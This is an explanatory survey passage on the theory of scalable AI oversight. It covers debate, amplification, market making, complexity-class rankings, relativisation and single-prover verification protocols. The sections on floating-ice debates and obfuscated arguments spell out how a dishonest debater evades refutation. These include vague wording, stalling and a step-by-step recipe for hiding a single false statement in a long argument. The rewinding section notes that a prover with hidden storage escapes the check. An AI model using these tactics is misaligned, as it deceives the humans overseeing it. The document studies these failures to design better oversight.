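This tree has 2ⁿ people at the bottom, while a debate about the same formula follows a single path to one of them. Debate saves this work by relying on the debaters to choose the right branch. In amplification, an independent copy with no position to defend answers each subquestion. A tree with *n* levels, like a debate, can't solve problems outside PSPACE.

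### Cross-examination and NEXP

When OpenAI's researchers held debates between people, the dishonest side often escaped refutation by being vague. In *Writeup*, an account of this work from the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with physics questions and an example about primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three are no greater than 5 and that two are "between 5 and 10". If Bob challenges the second count, she says she was including 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If he objects that she counted 5 twice, she says she was excluding it from the second count.

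Here Bob could ask what "between" means. But some concepts take more words to define than the judge has time to read. In one physics debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice plus the air. The honest debater couldn't reliably explain the trick in the space allowed.

Their solution was cross-examination, which lets Bob question a copy of Alice from just after she made her claim, before she knew which part he would challenge. Whichever meaning of "between" the copy gives, one part of her argument becomes false, and Bob can challenge that part. If different copies give different meanings, he can show the judge the contradiction.

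In theory, letting Bob question isolated copies of Alice raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, because it holds her to a claim far too long to write down. For example, Alice might claim that a floor 2ⁿ tiles wide has a valid tiling. Bob can ask the copies which tile goes in any given place. If they answer consistently, their answers in effect commit her to a complete tiling. If no valid tiling exists, two neighbouring tiles must break the rules, and Bob, who knows everything Alice knows, can show the judge those two. If the copies answer inconsistently, Bob can ask about the same place until two of them disagree. The copies play the same role as the separated provers in a two-prover proof, and Bob makes the polynomial encoding unnecessary.

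Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination also seemed to help in practice, but they had a serious worry about training. Under cross-examination, a debater does best by being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, even though the opponent is also a copy of it. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which teammates must make the same choice but can't coordinate in secret. They believed this game has no equilibrium. If so, debate with cross-examination reaches the larger class, but the prediction that self-play would settle into honest play no longer follows. The proof also still depends on Bob being able to find any error, and in *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano considered what happens when he can't.

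### Hubinger's catalogue

On 16 July 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which lists proposals of this kind by complexity class. He defined a proposal as "accessing" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some polynomial-time strategy under which any optimally trained model always answers correctly. The human may consult the model during training, and the model can have unlimited computing power. Six days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger moved three of the proposals to higher classes.

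| Proposal | 16 July 2020 | 22 July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person who has no help | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification with pointers | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | R | R |

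EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and it lies between PSPACE and NEXP. R contains every problem that some algorithm can solve in finite time. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the method described above imitative amplification. In the approval-based version, the model learns to produce answers that a person, helped by the model, approves of. Recursive reward modelling trains a reward model on such a person's evaluations, and a second model then learns to maximise the reward that the first assigns.

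Hubinger's proofs have people simulate a computer. In his first proof for amplification, a person receives a snapshot of the computer's memory, carries out one step of the program and passes the new snapshot to the next copy. The snapshot has to be short enough for a person to read, so this method covers only problems in PSPACE. In the revised proof, people ask about one memory cell at a time, with questions such as "What is in this cell at step *i*?" The answer depends only on a few cells at step *i* − 1, and the contents at step 0 are known. Even if the program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the number of any step has at most 31 digits, so the questions stay short. But the tree has as many levels as the program has steps, so the limit for a tree with *n* levels doesn't apply.

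Pointers remove the limit on memory. A pointer is a short reference to a text of any length, like a link to a file. If people can pass pointers to each other, each person can open the memory at the place where the program is working, change one symbol and pass on a new pointer. The work per step no longer depends on the size of the memory, so the chain of people can run any program that eventually stops.

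### Market making

Hubinger had introduced market making three weeks earlier, in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model predicts what a person will end up believing about a question. A second model, the adversary, then produces the argument that would move the person furthest from that prediction. The first model predicts again given this argument, and the process repeats until its predictions stop changing. The developers keep the first model and discard the adversary.

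The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can change the odds of an event. If shares that pay a dollar when the event happens cost 40 cents, a trader who can raise its probability to 60% should buy shares before doing so. When no trader can profit by moving the price, it reflects everything traders could do. Similarly, a stable prediction should reflect every argument the person could hear. Hubinger acknowledged that the predicted belief could still be false if false arguments are more convincing than true ones.

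A commenter objected that market making reaches only NP. Suppose a person who can add only two numbers at a time wants the sum of a long list. A debate can settle this by repeated halving, as it does with the primes. In market making, the person has no reason to trust the adversary's claim about half the list, so the adversary has to go through all of it. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the first model's predictions. For example, it could cite predictions of 31 for the first half and 24 for the second, and the person would only have to check that these add up to 55. If the model is right about single numbers, only correct predictions about pairs can be stable, then only correct predictions about groups of four, and so on up to the whole list.

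The commenter next objected that nothing prevents these citations from going in a circle. The model's belief that 8 − 5 = 2 could rest on its belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. Hubinger answered that for any computable question the person can, in theory, insist that each step refer to a smaller question. The commenter doubted that people could do this in practice. Amplification has the same weakness, because a copy further down the tree may not know that someone above it has already asked the same question. In a debate, the opponent can at least point out a circle if it is short enough to show.

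### Does a larger class make a proposal better?

Another objection, raised in replies to the catalogue, applied to almost every proposal on the list. In practice, nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P as those problems grow, so if perfect training would produce such a machine, nobody can train a model that perfectly. The arguments that these proposals are safe assume perfect training, so they don't show that the models people actually build would be safe. On this reasoning, placing a proposal in a very large class counts against it, because it shows how far the safety argument is from any model that could exist.

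Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that the theorems are only analogies. P stands for the problems people can solve themselves, so the first premise becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. He compared the theorems to proofs that a learning algorithm would work under ideal conditions. Those conditions never hold, but he would still trust an algorithm more if it started from such a proof. He found the new proofs less compelling than the original one for debate because they have people simulate a computer one step at a time, which he didn't expect any of these methods to do in practice. The debate proof instead relies on narrowing down a disagreement, which is also the reason to expect real debates to reward honesty.

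Hubinger, too, called his proofs "something like analogies". He agreed that arguments about perfectly trained models may not carry over to real ones, but did not think this was necessarily bad news. He thought it meant that researchers also need guarantees that hold away from the equilibrium.

That concession seems right, but the ranking then has little practical use, since the classes describe only the equilibrium. The proofs for the largest classes also require very long chains of steps without a single error. If people make a mistake once in a million steps, a chain of ten million steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing no errors, and an ordinary computer runs that many steps in a fraction of a second. The ranking also depended on how hard people had looked for proofs. The classes are only lower bounds, except for debate's, whose upper limit was already known, and amplification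 rose from PSPACE to EXP in six days without any change to the method.

### What became of the proposals

Work on amplification faded without an announcement. When Barnes explained debate in April 2021 on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, she began by saying that it was closely related to amplification. The book summaries appeared later that year and used the same kind of decomposition. By then Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC has more recently looked for ways to estimate a neural network's average output from its internal weights more efficiently than by running it on random samples. Its move to a different line of work doesn't show whether amplification works. The 2018 paper left its central assumption, that people can split up real tasks well enough, to future work, and the two tests with people gave mixed results.

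The record of a decision is clearer in Hubinger's case. In his research agenda from around 2020, he proposed training models to be "myopic", which on one reading meant giving the answer that the model expects HCH would give. According to an introduction to the document, the agenda is halted and Hubinger's views have since shifted. This isn't a specific rejection of market making or of the ranking.

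Others have occasionally returned to market making. The AI Alignment Forum's topic page, *Market making (AI safety technique)*, is a stub that lists three posts, none later than 2022. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes built a small version with openly available language models and found that they could play the roles, but did not implement the training steps. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), a market maker posts prices for claims, and language models trade on them until the prices settle. The paper credits the idea to "Holmes, 2020", although Hubinger proposed it that year.

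Work on the ranking seems to have stopped with the revision of 22 July 2020. Hubinger neither withdrew it nor extended it to cover the guarantees away from equilibrium that he had said were needed.

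## Arguments whose flaws neither debater can find

The complexity results for debate all rely on an honest debater who can find any error in the opponent's case. In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI had people debate physics problems, and the results made them doubt that debaters with ordinary limits can do this.

### Debates about floating ice

The debaters understood physics well and the judges didn't, which stood in for the gap between a capable AI system and its supervisor. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a worse answer using whatever tactic might work. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the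 same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same amount. A question about slinkies caused trouble. Videos show clearly what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why, so the debaters had no arguments to use.

The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They had first planned to collect many verdicts and test whether debate beat simpler ways of informing a judge, such as showing a single explanation. They dropped that plan partly because the theory predicts a systematic advantage for honesty, so a small statistical edge wouldn't have been enough.

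Judges recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, tended to rush. The team later used a similar service, Positly, and accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Debates remained unreliable even when smart, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, so the team concluded that the rules of the debate were at fault.

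### Closing the loopholes

They worked in a loop: hold debates, find the tactic that let the dishonest side escape, change the rules and try again.

The first tactic was evasion. In one early debate in free text, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what "the density varying" meant, then added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which points each side had answered. The team therefore introduced a format in which each debater makes a few short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round, which should concern something very narrow.

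Dishonest debaters could then make claims that were each true but misleading together, often by breaking the problem down in the wrong way, which left the honest debater with no false claim to attack. So the team added a question to every round about which answer the claims in that round support, and let the honest debater dispute that instead. When dishonest debaters turned to ambiguous wording, the team introduced cross-examination.

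A liar could also stall. If the rules chose at random which debater would pick the next claim to examine, the liar could return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate would never reach anything the judge could assess. On AXRP, Barnes explained that a liar who can force a draw is as much of a problem as one who can win, because debates that always end in draws are useless. The remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time they chose. An honest debater who knows where the error is regains those points by reaching it, while a liar facing a correct argument keeps losing points because there is no error to find.

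Debates about probabilities needed a different scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob says 98%, and Alice says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, Alice wins 98% of the time by overstating her confidence. Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a score that measures how much the evidence favours one forecast over the other. With natural logarithms, Alice gains about 0.02 points on Bob when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so she loses about 0.09 points on average by exaggerating.

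The team also had to deal with claims that depend on each other. Bob may be sure that two of Alice's claims can't both be true but not know which one is false. If he gives each a 50% chance, the judge may conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true, when Bob knows the chance is zero. Under the revised rules, Bob gives the probability of the second claim assuming the first is true, so he can answer 0%.

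### Is RSA-2048 prime?

These changes left one problem unsolved. The team's 2019 rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win with a very large argument containing a small mistake that the honest debater couldn't find. In their December 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often do this, and said they had no fix. They used the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument that reaches a false conclusion and has a flaw neither debater can find.

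They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding the two primes is extremely hard. A number can fail a primality test without revealing its factors. For example, if 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't identify 3 or 5 as factors.

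Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number *X* and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. Apart from itself, it has no prime factor larger than *X*.

Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't tell which. If he could reliably tell whether there was a factor below any given *X*, he could find the smaller prime in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the search range.

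Bob's own argument is that a primality test shows the number isn't prime, and that the test is reliable. He proves the test is reliable by stating a lemma and showing that reliability follows from it. Alice can reply, as he did to her, that one of those steps is wrong but she doesn't know which. The judge now has two arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error but can't locate it.

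Alice can make Bob's task harder by splitting the range of possible factors into many intervals and claiming, for each interval, that it contains no factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that at most two of these claims are false, and that Bob has to check every interval to be sure of finding a false one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. A proof that a primality test works is fairly short, so Alice should be able to find any error in it, and Bob might persuade the judge that she could. They were more worried about ordinary subjects, where honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

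### A recipe for hiding a mistake

They believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. Their recipe runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to support your answer.
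3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and keep going.

They worked out a version in formal logic that shows why this hides the mistake so well. To defend a false answer *F*, Alice asserts a related claim *A* and says that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these two statements is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Splitting both statements the same way, with new claims that are equally likely to be true or false, gives four statements, and the number doubles with each round. After 13 rounds there are 8,192 statements, and still only one is false. Alice doesn't know which one it is either, which helps her because Bob is a copy of the same model and would know anything she knew.

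Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, one of them flawed, and the judge checks 100 steps at random. The judge finds the flaw 1% of the time, and would have to check 5,000 steps for an even chance of finding it. If Bob knew where the flaw was, he could lead the judge to it in 14 moves by repeatedly halving the argument, as in the debate about primes. Without that knowledge, his choices are no better than random, and training would reward Alice for the lie in 99 debates out of 100.

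A judge who refused to trust any argument this long would also reject many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics for comparison, and each had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument complete. The two sides' largest disagreement about any one statement was between roughly 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics. Small doubts also add up. If 30 independent steps each had a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be 29%.

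An honest expert might still sense that an argument is wrong. Physicists know from the conservation of energy that a perpetual-motion machine can't work, even when they can't immediately find the mistake in the inventor's explanation. In that case Bob can cite conservation of energy, which the judge may accept. But often his reason will be experience, such as a feeling that this way of setting up the problem usually leads to a mess. When a reader suggested a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated, the reply was that reasons of this kind are hard to defend in a debate. Barnes said on AXRP that she might be suspicious of an argument about mechanics that didn't take the usual shortcut of using energy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

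### From PSPACE and NEXP to MA

The theorem that DEBATE = PSPACE and its extension to NEXP still hold, because both assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Bob lacks here. With unlimited power, he would factor RSA-2048 and name the false claim. Improving the judge wouldn't help, because even a judge who could check any single step without error would still have to be shown the flawed one.

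Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real models, despite their limits, would learn internal concepts that let them answer questions whose full justification would be exponentially long in terms people can follow. The debaters would then translate only the disputed parts for the judge. But the judge can only follow arguments in the judge's own terms, and a concept that helps a model answer a question quickly doesn't necessarily help it find a mistake in an argument built from entirely different concepts.

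Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, the prover, writes one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur, the verifier, checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins. MA is roughly NP with a randomised checker, and many theorists suspect that the two classes are equal.

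A reader proposed that each debater write out a complete argument, in language the judge understands, before the debate begins. Bob could then quote any unsupported sentence in Alice's argument, and she would have to point to the sentences that support it. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full, so this limit comes from the longer ones.

In complexity terms, this reduces debate to about the level of learning from people's ratings, which Irving and colleagues had matched with NP. In practice, debate might still do more than ratings. If developers have the resources, they can have the debaters write out their arguments and use a model trained to imitate a human judge to check every step. Barnes and Christiano thought people might be able to verify arguments too large to understand unaided, as long as those arguments were small compared with the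 computation used in training.

They also allowed for robust arguments, whose conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least 5% of the steps are flawed. Then, if it is false, 100 random checks have less than a 1% chance of missing every flaw, however long the argument is. But they believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust.

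Knowledge that comes from patterns in data is especially hard to defend. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. In principle, the model could claim one success rate for the first half of its training data and another for the second, and let its opponent challenge either, just as Alice splits her count of primes. But neither debater remembers how the rule did on each example, so neither can tell which half to challenge. For such cases, Christiano turned to "learning the prior", or imitative generalisation, which is meant to give people grounds for trusting what a model has generalised from data without a step-by-step argument.

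The obstacle also affects amplification, where the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a tree of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer. People can't always distinguish such a tree from a sound one by the final answer alone, and amplification was supposed to save them the work of going through the whole tree.

### How strong is the evidence?

Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that Irving and others had raised the general problem of intractable optimal play years earlier. They added the observation that people arguing in ordinary language could often create the problem on purpose, in a way that seemed hard to tell from honest argument. This counts against the first of the five predictions, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because with an obfuscated argument Alice only has to choose plausible claims, while Bob has to search through all of them for the flaw.

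The experimental result is weaker than its influence suggests. Barnes said on AXRP that the team hadn't robustly shown that the tactic works. They had constructed some of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone could get good at making them, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The honest debaters may also have chosen their arguments badly, and might have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that their case would survive a mistake in any one of them. The logical construction is sound, but it doesn't show how often a liar can find enough suitable fifty-fifty claims about a real subject.

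One possible countermeasure, proposed in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is to test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. In the factoring example, Bob can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If she confidently denies that it has a factor in an interval that contains one, he can produce the factor. The paper also described two limits of this test. Alice must be unable to tell Bob's invented problem from the real one, or she can say "I don't know" only when she is being tested. For some problems, including certain ones based on cryptographic hash functions (which scramble data in a way that is very hard to reverse), Bob has no practical way to invent an example whose answer he knows.

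The problem was still central to plans for using debate in 2025. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) called it the primary way debate might fail to reach the verdict that fully expanding the argument would give. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) described avoiding it as "an area of active research". A newer protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), mitigates the problem for arguments stable enough to tolerate small errors and rejects the rest.

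There is little evidence so far about whether language models run into the same obstacle. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models (one to eight billion parameters) to use the newer protocol on questions about long reading passages. The models barely learned to debate. The one that estimated whether claims were true stayed at around 60% accuracy in the smallest version, and the one making the arguments often produced claims that had little to do with the question. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow, built no set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation, so their result can't show whether a competent AI debater would discover the tactic or whether its opponent could defeat it.

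More capable models may not have reached that point either. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that current models can debate for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. He expected obfuscated arguments to threaten any method of scalable oversight once models are too capable for people to supervise directly. A model might be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, in which case the claim would win by default. Although Irving had helped design the 2025 protocol, he said of the problem as a whole, "We don't have a good solution".

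## Treating human judgement as an oracle

Debate fails on obfuscated arguments because the judge relies on an opponent to find a flaw that the opponent can't locate. A single-prover interactive proof has no opponent and, by the theorem IP = PSPACE, can decide the same problems as debate. The reason to train two debaters anyway is that the proof of IP = PSPACE works when the thing being checked is a formula, but not when part of it is human judgement.

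### Why the polynomial trick fails for people

Suppose a client wants to know how many clauses of a contract a lawyer would object to. The contract has four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, and the lawyer would object only to clause 10. If *x* and *y* are the first and second digits, the polynomial *x*(1 − *y*) describes the lawyer's verdicts, because it equals 1 for clause 10 and 0 for the others.

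A prover could claim that there is one objection, and the two parties could run the protocol behind IP = PSPACE, which replaces one digit per round with a random number. Suppose they work modulo 101 and the verifier picks 5 and 7. At the end, the verifier has to compute the polynomial *x*(1 − *y*) at that point by itself, which gives 5 × (1 − 7) = −30, or 71 modulo 101. If it had a formula, it could replace "*x* and *y*" with *xy* and "not *x*" with 1 − *x*, then substitute any numbers. But it has no formula for the lawyer. It can only ask the lawyer about clauses, and there is no clause (5, 7), so it can't compute the value this way.

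The verifier could work out the value from the real verdicts. If clause numbers have *n* digits and *h*(*b*) is the verdict on clause *b*, the value at a point *r* is

$$\tilde h(r)=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^n} h(b)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_i b_i+(1-r_i)(1-b_i)\bigr).$$

This sum has a term for every clause, so the lawyer would have to read the whole contract, which is what the client wanted to avoid. Asking the prover for the value doesn't help, because the verifier has nothing left to check it against. If the lawyer gave a number for clause (5, 7) anyway, it would almost certainly not fit the other verdicts.

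Complexity theorists call a black box of this kind an oracle, meaning that anyone can ask it questions but nobody can inspect how it works. A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle. Chang, Chor and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, because the equality fails with probability one when the oracle's answers are chosen at random. The proof of MIP = NEXP uses a similar encoding, and that theorem doesn't relativise either.

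The proof that DEBATE = PSPACE still works when human judgement is treated as an oracle. Debaters choose ordinary text, and the judge runs the final check *H* once, on that text, so *H* can include questions to a person. If a lawyer is judging a debate about a contract with 1,024 clauses, the debaters can keep halving the disputed range, and after ten challenges the lawyer reads one clause. The proof that cross-examination takes debate to NEXP also still works. When part of the computation is a person, debate can therefore rely on the opponent to expose false claims, whereas the proof of IP = PSPACE relies on a polynomial.

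### The relativisation rule

In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute turned this into a heuristic for cases where people do the judging. As Chen and colleagues quote it, an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. If the verifier is a computer program, researchers can still use the stronger theorems. A theorem that relativizes isn't necessarily useful, because a shared oracle models the limits of human judgement but leaves out the limits of the AI systems, and those limits are the source of obfuscated arguments.

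The rule excludes most cryptographic methods for checking other people's computations, including the short proofs now common in blockchains, because they need a complete mathematical description of the computation. Debate satisfies the rule, and Chen and colleagues say that the aim of relativisation drove researchers to study it. They wrote down the rule seven years after the first debate paper, so this may partly be an explanation added afterwards. The explanation fits more recent theory better, since doubly efficient debate, a 2024 version for debaters with limited computing power, treats human judgement as an oracle from the start.

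The rule only disqualifies the known proof of IP = PSPACE, so some other protocol with one prover might still have worked with human judgement as the oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no such protocol works for every computation. (ROM is the random oracle model, in which the oracle is a function chosen at random.) They were studying proofs that verify other proofs, a topic in cryptography, but the theorem applies here too. For any *t*, there is a computation of about *t* steps for which the verifier must ask the oracle on the order of *t* questions, roughly as many as it would need without the prover. This holds even if the verifier has long conversations with the prover, spends far more time on its other calculations, or can assume that a cheating prover has limited computing power.

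To see why, suppose the lawyer would approve all 1,024 clauses of the contract, and an honest prover convinces a verifier who has the lawyer read 100 of them. Now suppose the lawyer would reject one clause, picked at random. The claim is then false, but a dishonest prover can send the same messages as the honest one by pretending that the lawyer approved that clause. The verifier can notice only if the clause is among the 100 the lawyer reads, which has a chance of about 10%. When every answer matters, the verifier has to check nearly all of them. In a debate, Bob would point to the clause.

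### Spot checks

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the lawyer would object to 30% of the clauses, checking whether the lawyer objects to more than half is 5%-robust, because changing 5% of the verdicts raises the share to at most 35%. Checking whether the lawyer approves every clause isn't robust when the answer is yes, because one changed verdict makes it no. When answers determine which question comes next, a wrong answer can change the later questions, but accurate answers to those questions don't count as further errors.

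For robust computations one prover is enough. The simplest of their protocols works like this:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the person, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. After this it can't change an entry without being caught.
3. It proves, using a method Joe Kilian published in 1992, that it knows a record which matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed output. The person plays no part in this step, because the answers are now just data.
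4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the person.

If the output is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. The chance that every check misses them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx 13.5\%.$$

For ε = 5% that takes 40 questions, and about 270 questions bring the chance below one in a million. Both numbers are the same whether the contract has a thousand clauses or a million.

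Chen and colleagues give four protocols. The counts below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Cheating provers it withstands | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, and no question depends on an earlier answer | Any | 1/ε |
| Robust, with *d* layers of questions that depend on earlier layers | Any | *d*/ε |
| Robust, with questions in any order | Those with limited computing power | 1/ε |
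| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Those with limited computing power | 1 |

To withstand a prover with unlimited computing power, the verifier must do more calculation as the computation grows, though the person still answers few questions.

The protocol in the last row needs no robustness. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, learns both polynomials' values there, and asks the oracle whether the answer value matches the question value. If even one recorded answer is wrong, the answer polynomial differs from the true one. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a single question almost certainly exposes the error.

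But this question is usually about something like clause (5, 7). Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle can answer at such points, which a person can't. They suggest a database, such as the web, as an example of an oracle that can be converted into a low-degree polynomial. By the sum above, though, each answer at a random point depends on every entry, so answering even one question may mean going through the whole database. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2009 that IP = PSPACE still holds if the parties can query an oracle's polynomial extension, and this protocol relies on a similar kind of query.

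Neither result really breaks the institute's rule. The protocols for robust computations relativise, and the protocol for polynomials works only because the oracle is unlike a person. But the results do undercut many people's inference from the rule that human judgement always requires a second prover.

### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) uses a difference between AI systems and the provers of classical theory. Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later, and the model won't remember anything that happened in between.

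In the protocol, the prover works out a long record but doesn't send it. For each entry the verifier wants to see, it restores the prover to the moment it fixed the record and asks for that entry alone. The prover can't adapt one answer to another because it never sees the verifier's other questions. This holds the prover to its record, so the protocol needs no cryptographic fingerprint. Cross-examination uses isolated copies of a debater for a similar purpose.

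After a one-time pass over the description of the computation, the verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. The number of questions to the oracle is still about 1/ε. The prover's work grows only linearly with the computation, and the guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues question the wisdom of relying on unproven cryptographic assumptions when AI is bringing them under closer scrutiny.

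The guarantee no longer holds if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model that can write to an outside file could save notes there about earlier questions.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle was a network like the original judge. The computation gave this network many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote of its answers on whether the image showed a given digit. With 256 votes, the verifier checked a median of 76. With 67 million votes, it checked 80, and its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. Compared with counting the votes directly, the verifier took about an eighth of the time and the prover took about 60 times as long.

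The experiment demonstrates well that the query count stays flat, but the task was easy. The researchers picked 50 images on which the vote was already robust, and its robustness stayed around 30%. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many votes itself. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, and the questions in this task did not.

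### Checking an answer without seeing the data

Cryptographers call a proof *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, like Peggy's proof about the two balls. Such a proof would be useful when an AI system works from confidential data. An employer may need to know whether someone is fit to work at heights, for instance, without seeing the medical records behind the assessment.

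Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that zero-knowledge oversight is impossible in general when the check involves an oracle. The result holds even if the verifier can run for longer than the original computation, and even under a weaker standard of privacy, which requires only that the verifier can't recover the whole secret.

Their version of the argument is roughly this: a drug company claims to have a molecule that passes all of a laboratory's tests, and wants to keep the molecule's structure secret from a partner. A dishonest company could pick a structure at random and act as though it had passed. The partner can catch this only by asking the laboratory about that structure, which requires knowing it. So a partner who can't be fooled learns the secret even when the company is honest.

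A second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the structure, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the partner. Debate shares this limit with the one-prover protocols, although it avoids the earlier limit on the number of questions.

Chiesa and colleagues use digital signatures to get around the problem. The laboratory signs each result with a signature that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. The company then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a complete set of signed results that support its claim. The partner never contacts the laboratory. This works for every computation that uses an oracle, robust or not, given a standard assumption about hash functions. The partner must still trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and keep its signing key private, and the laboratory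 still sees every question.

They also present signatures as a general alternative for scalable oversight, but signatures seem less promising where human attention is scarce. With spot checks, an AI system can predict what the lawyer would say about each clause, and the lawyer only has to confirm a sample instead of reading and signing all 1,024 clauses. Signing every clause saves work only if many other people later need to check the result.

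### Scattered and systematic errors

Chen and colleagues want to avoid debate because it needs two systems of equal ability, a reason for them to oppose each other, and one of them to argue for the truth. Irving and colleagues expected competition to produce an honest debater, since a debater wins by exposing a lie. But if training fails to produce one, the debate theorem offers no protection. A protocol with one prover doesn't assume that anyone is honest.

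It instead assumes that the task is robust, and many important tasks aren't. One ruinous clause makes a contract bad even if the other 1,023 clauses are good. An obfuscated argument with a single false statement isn't robust either. A capable opponent could find the ruinous clause, but perhaps not the false statement.

Debate also needs robustness when judges make mistakes, as with the judge who thought 91 was prime. Hilton and Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore proposes a version of debate in which, under optimal play, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds up when a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The 2025 prover-estimator protocol has a similar requirement. So when the judge is fallible, dropping the second debater doesn't add a robustness requirement. The second debater is also less useful on robust tasks, because random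 checks already have a fair chance of finding a problem.

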